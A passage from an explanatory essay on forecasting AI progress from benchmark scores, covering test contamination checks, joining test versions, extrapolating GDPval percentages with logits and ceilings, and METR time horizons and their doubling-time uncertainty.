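A more serious possibility is that a model has seen the test's tasks or answers. The best check is to use new tasks of the same kind. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, because it was concerned that models might have seen the older flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on flaws from June to August 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models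 had memorised. But GPT-6 Astra's large lead on the new set is good evidence that it really was better.

GDPval allows the same check because 1,100 of its tasks remain unpublished. If a new model scored much higher than an older one on the public tasks but only slightly higher on the unpublished ones, the likely reason would be exposure to the public tasks or narrow training.

### Why two versions cannot simply be joined

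When a test changes, adjusting all the old scores by the difference between one model's scores on the two versions can fail. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) shows why. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the public record instead, after finding that it could not support the forecast without strong assumptions.

Part of the audit compares versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measure, using seven AI systems with results on both. Costa put the horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a doubling, and fitted a straight line from the old results to the new ones, with a slope of 1.206.

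Suppose two models had horizons of one hour and four hours on the old version, a gap of two doublings. If the slope were 1, the gap would still be two doublings on the new version. The horizons there might be 1.5 hours and 6 hours, and multiplying every old result by 1.5 would convert it. With a slope of 1.206, the gap is about 2.4 doublings, so the stronger model's horizon is 5.3 times as long as the other's instead of four times, and no single multiplier can convert both results.

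This changes the apparent speed of progress. If horizons doubled every six months on the old version, the same models would show a doubling about every five months on the new one. A forecaster who used results from the old version up to some date and from the new version after it would see progress speed up at that date, even if the models' rate of improvement had not changed.

With only seven systems, the slope is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390. A 16-fold difference on the old version could therefore correspond to anything from a 17-fold to a 47-fold difference on the new one. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so the finding of a slope above 1 doesn't depend on any single system. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems with results on both versions.

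The answer can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. For six systems with results on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.312 using plain percentages. Using logits, the logarithms of the odds, it was 0.976, close to the slope of 1 that would mean scores on the two tests differ by a constant amount. With only six systems, a real difference from 1 could easily go unnoticed. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning, so even a slope of exactly 1 would not make it the same test.

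### Many results from few sources

Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. The original plan was to relate the computing power used in training to what the systems could do, measured mainly by METR's time horizon, but only seven systems had both a training-compute estimate and a 50% time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every one from 2026.

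Companies decide what to disclose, so these gaps aren't random. A trend through the seven systems with both numbers might not hold for the newest closed models, which are usually the ones being forecast.

Most of the results also came from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73.2%). Although 16 sources appear in the record, Costa calculates that it is about as concentrated as if 1.85 equally large sources had supplied it. A fault in METR's tasks could push all 52 results in the same direction, so a statistical method that treated them as independent would produce too narrow a range.

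Costa does not present this as a criticism of METR, whose careful documentation made the audit possible. Costa alone chose the 62 systems, partly for the records that the planned analysis needed, and another selection would give different percentages. Costa calls them an audit sample rather than a census and lists four known systems that are left out.

The GDPval table relies even more on a single source, since OpenAI made the test, ran it and reported every score. GDPval-AA is run by a different organisation with different graders, but it uses the same tasks. If the 220 tasks are unusually well suited to AI, both tests will overstate models' abilities.

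### Building a clean series

1. Decide what to track before collecting scores. For GDPval, this means the win-or-tie rate on the 220 public tasks, and either one company's models or the best model from any company.

2. Get each score from whoever ran the test. Press reports are useful for finding scores, but they often leave out whether ties count. Date each score by the model's release, and note separately when the score came out, because testers sometimes run old models with newer tools.

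3. Record the test version, tools, effort setting, grader and number of tasks beside each score. Where the source does not give one of these, write "not stated" instead of guessing.

4. Measure gains between models in the same table where possible. If a later table has a different score for an old model, keep both scores and look for the reason in the footnotes.

5. Start a new series when the test version, the graders or the reference point of a rating changes. Connect it to the old one only through models with results on both, ideally ranging from weak to strong, and carry the uncertainty of the connection into the forecast.

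6. Add a row for each major model that has no score. A run of empty rows shows that a developer has stopped reporting, which is easy to miss in a list of published results.

7. Mark the scores that share tasks, graders or a publisher. Then look for at least one test that shares none of these, preferably with private or newly written tasks, and see whether it moved in the same direction.

8. Repeat the analysis without the doubtful rows. In the GDPval table, three scores certainly count wins and ties, and only two of those come from the same stated effort setting. They are less than two months apart.

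## Extrapolating a percentage score

Three scores are very little data, but they are enough for a backtest. A forecaster can predict GPT-5.5's 84.9% from GPT-5.2's 70.9% and GPT-5.4's 83.0%, then measure the error.

### The gain over the past year

The most common forecast assumes that next year's gain will be similar to last year's. Last year's gain is the difference between two scores, and which two can depend on the day it is calculated. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI's best GDPval score was GPT-5's 39.0%. A year earlier, the best among the models OpenAI has scored was GPT-4o's 12.5%, so the year's gain was 26.5 points. GPT-5.2 came out the next day and raised the year's gain to 58.4 points, although the pace of AI progress had not doubled overnight.

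Shorter gaps make this worse. In OpenAI's March table, the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex also scored 70.9%. It came out in February, 28 days before GPT-5.4. A forecaster who used those two models would have found a gain of 12.1 points in four weeks and predicted a score of 104% for late April.

Two scores also can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down, because all three kinds of curve can pass through both. OpenAI described the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in several ways. In its announcement of GDPval, it wrote that performance had more than doubled along "a clear linear trend", and also that it had more than tripled in a year. (The rise from 12.5% to 39.0% is slightly more than a tripling, in about 15 months.) Patwardhan and colleagues called progress "roughly linear" in the paper's final text, but Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025)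 quotes OpenAI's report as calling it "super-linear", meaning that the gains were accelerating. The paper had scores for two models in between, o4-mini and o3, but even four scores weren't enough to determine whether progress was linear or accelerating.

The choice of measure can change the gain as much as the choice of dates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the share of wins and ties rose from 38.8% for GPT-5 to 70.9% for GPT-5.2, a gain of 32.1 points. The share of clear wins rose from 35.5% to 49.8%, a gain of 14.3 points. Ties rose from 3.3% of comparisons to 21.1%, which accounts for more than half of the larger gain. The 39.0% in the GDPval paper very likely includes ties too, since it is close to the 38.8% reported here.

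### How steady progress makes an S-curve

Even an accurately measured gain means different things at different heights. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use, has a formula that shows why. It gives the chance that a model succeeds at a task:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. The number a sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If a is 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the task's difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below.

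Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. Let a be 1 and let ability rise by two units every year. The benchmark score is the average of the chances of success on the three kinds of task.

| Year | Ability (θ) | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 12% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | −2 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 21% |
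| 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 79% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 95% |

Ability rises by the same amount each year, but the score gains 16 points, then 29, 29 and 16, forming an S on a graph. In relative terms, the score quadruples in the first year and grows by a fifth in the last. The model improves mainly on easy tasks at first, then on all three kinds, and at the end only the hard tasks leave much room for improvement.

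*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. Here, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty, since a wider spread makes the S-curve less steep. This is an approximation, because the average of several S-curves with different midpoints is usually close to an S-curve of the same form, but not exactly one.

The logit straightens the S. To get it, divide the chance of success by the chance of failure and take the natural logarithm. Rearranging the formula above gives

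logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

So if ability rises steadily, the logit of the score rises in a straight line. A forecaster can extend that line and convert the result back to a percentage with p = 1/(1 + exp(−logit)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, a score of 10% has −2.20, and a score of 85% has 1.73.

A rise of one logit takes a model from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 85% to 94%. Under the formula, these are equal amounts of progress, even though the score more than doubles in the first case and rises by about a tenth in the last.

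Logits don't help much at the bottom of the curve, where there is little to measure. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 4%, a 60% increase but only about four more projects out of 240. *A Rosetta Stone* warns that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. It also finds that estimates of a new benchmark's difficulty are probably too high, because nearly all the models tested so far are still on the flat part at the bottom.

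### Predicting GPT-5.5

Suppose that on 5 March 2026, the day GPT-5.4 came out, a forecaster wanted to predict the GDPval score of a model that OpenAI would release on 23 April. (A real forecaster would have had to guess the date as well.)

The score had risen 12.1 points in the 84 days since GPT-5.2, or 0.144 points a day. Extending that trend in a straight line for another 49 days would add 7.1 points, for a score of 90.1%.

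The logit of 70.9% is 0.891 and the logit of 83.0% is 1.586. That is a rise of 0.695 over 84 days, or 0.00828 a day. At that rate, another 49 days would add 0.405, giving a logit of 1.991, which corresponds to 88.0%.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%. The straight line was 5.2 points too high and the logit line 3.1 points too high. The straight line would also have passed 100% around 1 July, which the logit line can never do.

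The logit line did modestly better, but it predicted a gain of 5.0 points when the true gain was 1.9. A forecast of no change would have missed by 1.9 points, a smaller error than either method's.

### The same test one step earlier

Extrapolation does not always run too high, as the step before that result shows. In autumn 2025, a forecaster had GPT-4o's 12.5% from May 2024 and GPT-5's 39.0% from August 2025, 451 days later. GPT-5.2 came out 126 days after GPT-5. A straight line gives 46.4% for that date, and a logit line gives 49.3%.

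The actual score was 70.9%, so the straight line was 24.5 points too low and the logit line 21.6 points too low. OpenAI gave slightly different scores elsewhere, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 38.8% for GPT-5, and using them lowers both predictions by a point or less. BusinessGhana reports that Tejal Patwardhan, the GDPval paper's first author, had said she expected the trend to continue, but OpenAI's models gained more than four times as many points as a straight-line trend implied.

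There were signs that the straight-line forecast was too low. Claude Opus 4.1 had already scored 47.6% in the same paper, which was above the straight-line forecast for OpenAI in December. OpenAI had also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could do better on GDPval, and it did. A careful forecaster might have gone above 50% on this evidence, but would have been very unlikely to go as high as 71%.

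Ties account for much of the forecast's error. Based on GPT-4o's published figures, nearly all of its 12.5% appear to have been outright wins. If so, a straight line through clear wins alone gives about 42% for December, 8 points below GPT-5.2's actual 49.8%. With ties included, the miss was 24 points. OpenAI doesn't explain why ties became so much more common. GPT-5.2's work may have been closer in quality to the professionals', or graders may have changed how they used the tie option.

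The table below gives the speed of each step, with a month counted as 30.4 days.

| Step | Days | Points per month | Logits per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 451 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 | 7.7 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 84 | 4.4 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 49 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The speed in the last column tripled and then fell back to its starting value. It would have stayed constant if ability had risen steadily and the formula were right. Some of the variation may be real, and some may come from changed settings or from measurement error, which matters more over short gaps. The slowdown at the end could also mean the scores were approaching a ceiling.

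### Ceilings below 100%

The formula assumes that a sufficiently able model would score 100%, but the highest score a model can reach may be lower. Patwardhan and colleagues list "no upper limit" among GDPval's advantages because they could replace the human baseline with stronger and stronger models. Scores against a new baseline would form a new series, though, and scores against the original human work still couldn't exceed 100%.

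One reason is that some tasks are ambiguous. Graders rated 8.3% of the public tasks as underspecified, and on these a model can make a sensible guess that the grader dislikes. Another reason is that some human deliverables are very good. Counting ties helps because the model then only has to match the human, but a grader may still prefer the human's version as a matter of taste.

Grader noise is harder to estimate. Graders sometimes pick the wrong deliverable, so even a model whose work is better on every task would score below 100%. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently and agree 71% of the time, as GDPval's graders did, each must be right about 82% of the time (ignoring ties), and that model would score about 82%.

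GPT-5.5 has already beaten that ceiling, so the calculation must be too pessimistic. This may be because agreement between graders varies with the model. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Presumably they would also agree more about a model whose work was plainly better. If so, the ceiling from noise rises as models improve, and a forecaster can't work it out from the average agreement rate alone.

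A forecast can include a ceiling L if ln(p/(L − p)) replaces the logit. The table repeats the March forecast with four ceilings and extends each curve to the end of the year.

| Assumed ceiling | Forecast for 23 April 2026 | Forecast for 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.0% | 98.3% |
| 95% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 86.3% | 89.9% |
| 86% | 84.9% | 86.0% |

All four curves pass exactly through the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so we can't use those scores to choose between the curves. Their forecasts are about 3 points apart in April and 12 points apart by December.

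GPT-5.5's score is much weaker evidence for a ceiling of 86% than it looks, even though that ceiling would have predicted the score exactly. A curve with a ceiling has three adjustable numbers (the ceiling, the steepness and the midpoint), so it can fit three scores perfectly, with no other scores left to test it. The fitted ceiling is also very sensitive to errors in the scores. If GPT-5.5's true score was 87%, which is possible given the grading uncertainty, the ceiling that fits is 93%. A model of progress with no ceiling and a slower pace after March would fit just as well.

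If a benchmark has a ceiling, many strong models should bunch up below it. OpenAI's April table shows some signs of this. The Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which did not beat the standard models, both scored about 82%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3%. A ceiling in the mid-80s would produce this pattern, but noise could too.

### Giving a range

A forecaster can turn these doubts into a range by varying each uncertain choice. For the forecast made on 5 March, it works like this:

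1. Vary the speed. By then the slowest step in the table was 0.10 logits a month and the fastest was 0.32.
2. Vary the ceiling. The slowest speed with a ceiling of 90% gives 84.0%, and the fastest speed with no ceiling gives 89.1%.
3. Add measurement error. The standard error of a score at this level could be as large as 2.5 points, and about 80% of errors fall within 1.28 standard errors, so add 3.2 points on each side.

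The result is a range from 81% to 92%, and GPT-5.5's 84.9% falls inside it.

The same method fails badly when applied one step earlier. In the autumn of 2025, the fastest rate of improvement a forecaster could have calculated was the one between GPT-4o and o3, which came out in April 2025 and scored 35.2%. Extrapolating at that rate gives 51% for December, and measurement error raises the top of the range to about 56%. The actual score was 70.9%, far above that range.

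The recipe failed because it assumed that the next step would be no faster than the earlier ones. A better range also allows the pace to change as much as it has before. From one step to the next in the table, the speed in logits more than tripled, then fell by about a fifth, then by about two thirds. Three changes are little evidence for any rule, but a range from a third of the last speed to three times that speed is at least consistent with the GDPval results so far. It would have raised the top of the autumn range to about 70% before any allowance for measurement error.

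Some benchmarks publish margins of error, so the third step requires no guessing. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 73.5% on APEX-Agents, plus or minus 4.9 points, and Claude Opus 5 a score of 65.8%, plus or minus 5.1. If the two errors are independent, the gain of 7.7 points has a margin of about 7.1, so the true gain could be from about 1 to 15 points. Both models did the same tasks, so the errors probably cancel in part, making the real margin smaller. Projecting the same gain over each of the next two releases would double both the gain and its margin.

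### When to stop

Extrapolating a test score stops being useful once the likely gain by the forecast date is no larger than the error in measuring it. GDPval's overall score had reached about that point by April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is somewhere between 1.1 and 3.5 points.

A forecast for the end of 2026 rules out very little, because almost any score a new model could plausibly get would fall in or near the forecast range. Starting from GPT-5.5's 84.9%, the slowest speed in the table gives 92%, the fastest gives 99%, and assuming a ceiling of 86% gives 86%.

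Extrapolating a saturated test can also mislead, because the flat top of the curve looks like a slowdown. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the scores of OpenAI's main models rose only from 92.4% to 93.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Over the same months, their scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath nearly doubled, from 18.8% to 35.4%.

Testers often recognise saturation before forecasters do. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond among its "legacy" evaluations, along with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-5.2. But being on that list does not prove that a benchmark is saturated, since the list also includes Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work that has a newer version in the current index.

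A test that is saturated overall can still be informative about some occupations, because models may still lose often in them. OpenAI still uses GDPval in this way. Its December study, *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), compares GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval with the growth in businesses' use of frontier models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation across 19 business departments as 0.34, which is weak and, with so few departments, could be chance. Still, the study shows that OpenAI has more recent GDPval results than the 84.9%. A forecaster who had those results by occupation, with enough tasks in each, could drop the saturated occupations and extrapolate the rest.

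## Extrapolating on a scale with no ceiling

Dropping GDPval's saturated occupations only delays the problem, because the others will reach their ceilings too. Two of the measures already mentioned have no maximum. METR's time horizon can keep rising because there is always a longer task, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can keep rising because harder tests still measure progress after easier ones saturate.

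### From human hours to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Calculating a time horizon takes five steps.

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones took. When several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. (The ordinary average would be two and a half.) Failed attempts don't count, and METR estimates a time for tasks that nobody completed.
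2. AI models attempt the same tasks. The first version had 170, from small pieces of software work to research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours.
3. For each model, METR fits an S-curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.
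5. METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The S-curve has the same form as the one in item response theory:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 0.7. The model then succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 33 minutes. If β were 1.4, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half.

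The scale has no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it only go up to a certain length. When a model solves nearly all of them, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the strongest models more precise, but by March Cotra was describing the benchmark as nearly saturated.

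The series also has gaps. METR warns on its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that some models get a result only some time after release and others never do.

### How the ECI links different tests

Epoch AI calculates the ECI with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method uses a table of scores with many gaps to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness.

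This is possible because some models take more than one test. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B 88% on an easy test with a steepness of 1. B is then two units more able than A. On a hard test with the same steepness, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units above B and four above A. A and C don't have to take the same test. Doing so would reveal little anyway, since the formula predicts that A would score 2% on the hard test and C 98% on the easy one.

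The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Because the formula depends only on differences, they had to choose a zero point, and they used the difficulty of an older test called WinoGrande. On this scale GPT-4 came out at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The published ECI uses the same method with different units.)

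The abilities of frontier models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the calculation does not use release dates. In late 2025 the researchers extended the line by three years, which put the frontier at about 4.4 in October 2028.

To make that number meaningful, they matched abilities to METR's time horizons and found that

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

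Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks, so pooling the tests helped. The forecast for October 2028 became a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. An ability of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The forecast therefore seems to use 168-hour weeks, and reading it as 17 working weeks would understate it about fourfold.

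The formula also turns steady growth in ability into exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours. Each yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. Anyone who says AI is improving exponentially therefore needs to specify the scale. Lewis would add that we don't know whether either scale measures ability in equal steps.

A single index also hides specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Converting the index into hours, as in the extrapolations that Naam criticises, adds another source of error.

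### Turning doubling times into yearly growth

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 23 months |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 48 times | 14 months |
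| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 12 months |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in forecasts. For example, one reanalysis of METR's data gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That interval implies growth by a factor of 5.1 to 9.5 in one year and 26 to 90 in two.

METR's original trend, covering 2019 to early 2025, had the seven-month doubling time. The original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though only six data points supported this. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January 2026 update, concluded that the faster pace was real and put it at tenfold growth a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing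 power. By November 2026, METR's results showed no sign of a slowdown.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published new results for public models, using a task set expanded with more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, states that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

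Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which its own researchers then graded. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than humans.

Accounts of the evaluation-design results differ. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. These statements can both be true if a design can earn a passing grade without being useful to METR staff. Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which is harder to reconcile with the grade for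 Opus 5.5 unless "borderline" doesn't count as clearing the bar.

On any of these readings, models improved at designing evaluations over the year. But a move from one verbal grade to another doesn't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to stay hard to establish. The 3.6-month figure comes from tasks that are easier to check, so it can't serve as the doubling time for evaluation design. The speed-up that Epoch AI measured did not appear on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools, although that comparison had only about a year of earlier data.

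### Why errors move horizons more than doubling times

METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves moved much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a failure after several hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. If everyone METR timed were faster or slower than typical by as much as individuals usually differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

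Multiplying every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because the trend is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon. If every human time were really twice what METR recorded, every model's horizon would double, and the whole trend line would move up with its slope unchanged. The effect on a forecast date is also modest. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by about eight if it is seven.

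Errors that grow or shrink with task length can change the slope. For example, stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's trend shows. The correction METR (2026) described in March, which fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves, cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR warned that results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as the tasks saturated.

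Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent an equal amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line through the easy stretch overstates how fast AI progressed there.

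The 80% horizons are the least certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts them at roughly a tenth of METR's figures, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hardest ones lower the average success rate. For one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes and the reanalysis estimated about 5.

Researchers connected with METR replied that its curve already reflects much of this variation, because METR fits it to all the tasks at each length. The reanalysis's author then withdrew the claim that METR had measured success only on tasks of typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR used the reanalysis's definition of an 80% horizon but got figures about twice METR's, while the reanalysis had got a tenth of METR's. The statistician suggested that the results could differ because of how each analysis handled estimated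 human times. People had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and METR had estimated the times for the rest.

### How people misread time horizons

One of the original paper's main authors listed common mistakes in a note that METR (2026) published in January. Several of them could ruin a forecast:

- A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for five hours. The five hours are the human's, and models are usually much faster when they succeed.
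- The estimates are not precise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author didn't know whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
- Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.
- A 50% horizon is not the length of task that an employer can safely delegate. Some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.
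- METR's data can't support a 99% horizon at all. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, since a fault rate of 2% would stop any model from reaching 99%.
- The 80% figure is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same curve as the 50% figure. If a model gets better only at the longest tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall.
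- Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. To estimate how much AI speeds up research, one has to know how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking.
- Horizons of months or years are hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human projects involve colleagues and feedback.

The author still stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and considered it more important than any single model's horizon.

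### Will the curve level off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fit a levelling-off curve just as well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models released up to November 2025 and estimated that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had tried a similar curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

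The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm. An error of 10% is 18 minutes on a three-hour horizon and one second on a ten-second horizon, so the few newest models largely determine which curve has the lower error. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves were fitted to different targets and that they checked theirs only against the data used to fit it.

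In their second argument, they suggest that a model's horizon depends on its base ability multiplied by the boost from training it to reason, and that each follows its own S-curve. Growth can then look exponential for years, because gains from a new technique speed up as gains from the previous one level off. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly, and flattens after the last inflection point. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues think that's plausible, but they wanted to show how fragile the forecast is.

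Later measurements count heavily against the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its maximum at the inflection point, which in this case is June 2025. Horizons then were surely no longer than the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, so the ceiling could be at most about 9.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours exceeded that, although its wide interval left room for doubt. The later horizon of a working week is about four times the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, but that gap is larger than the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

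The version with two S-curves has held up better. It puts the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and too few months have passed since then to show whether growth has begun to slow.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four possible shapes for the growth of ability. All four fit the past about equally well, but they lead to very different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years. (Some forecasts treat 125 years as the threshold for fully automated programming.)

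| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, so horizons double at a constant rate | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which can speed up or slow down | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, so each doubling is faster than the last | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three growing curves reach a one-month horizon within ten months of each other, but their dates for reaching a 125-year horizon span 31 months. The 2026 measurements make early saturation less likely, but they do little to show whether growth is steady or accelerating. The measured horizon rose from about five hours in November 2025 to about 40 hours in September 2026, which is three doublings in ten months, or one every 3.3 months. If each of those two measurements could be off by a factor of two, the doubling time could be anywhere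 from 2 to 10 months.

Assumptions about acceleration therefore matter more than the data in some long-range forecasts. METR's January note cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. Changing that number alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### How far ahead to extrapolate

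Suppose a forecaster starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026. A year later, a doubling time of seven months gives about 130 hours and one of 3.6 months gives about 400. That threefold difference is not much larger than the possible error in the starting level. After three years, the forecasts are about 1,400 hours and 41,000 hours, or roughly eight months and 20 years of full-time work. By then the starting level hardly matters, and the choice of doubling time changes the answer 29-fold, even if the curve keeps its shape.

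METR's original forecast shows that a well-measured growth rate can still mislead over a long range. It projected that horizons would double every seven months and reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, models would reach 167 hours by late 2027 even if growth slowed to that rate again. The date moved up mainly because horizons started doubling faster, and errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans had little to do with it.

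The best-supported claim is therefore that horizons on software and research tasks with checkable answers will probably grow three- to tenfold in a year. A claim about one model's exact horizon has less support and should include the uncertainty interval, especially at 80% success. Predictions of when models will reach horizons of many years have even less support, because they depend mostly on the choice of curve. Forecasters can avoid much of the uncertainty about absolute horizon lengths by predicting the ratio between two horizons instead of a number of hours, as long as both are measured with the same version of METR's test.

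## Comparing benchmark trends with work done inside AI companies

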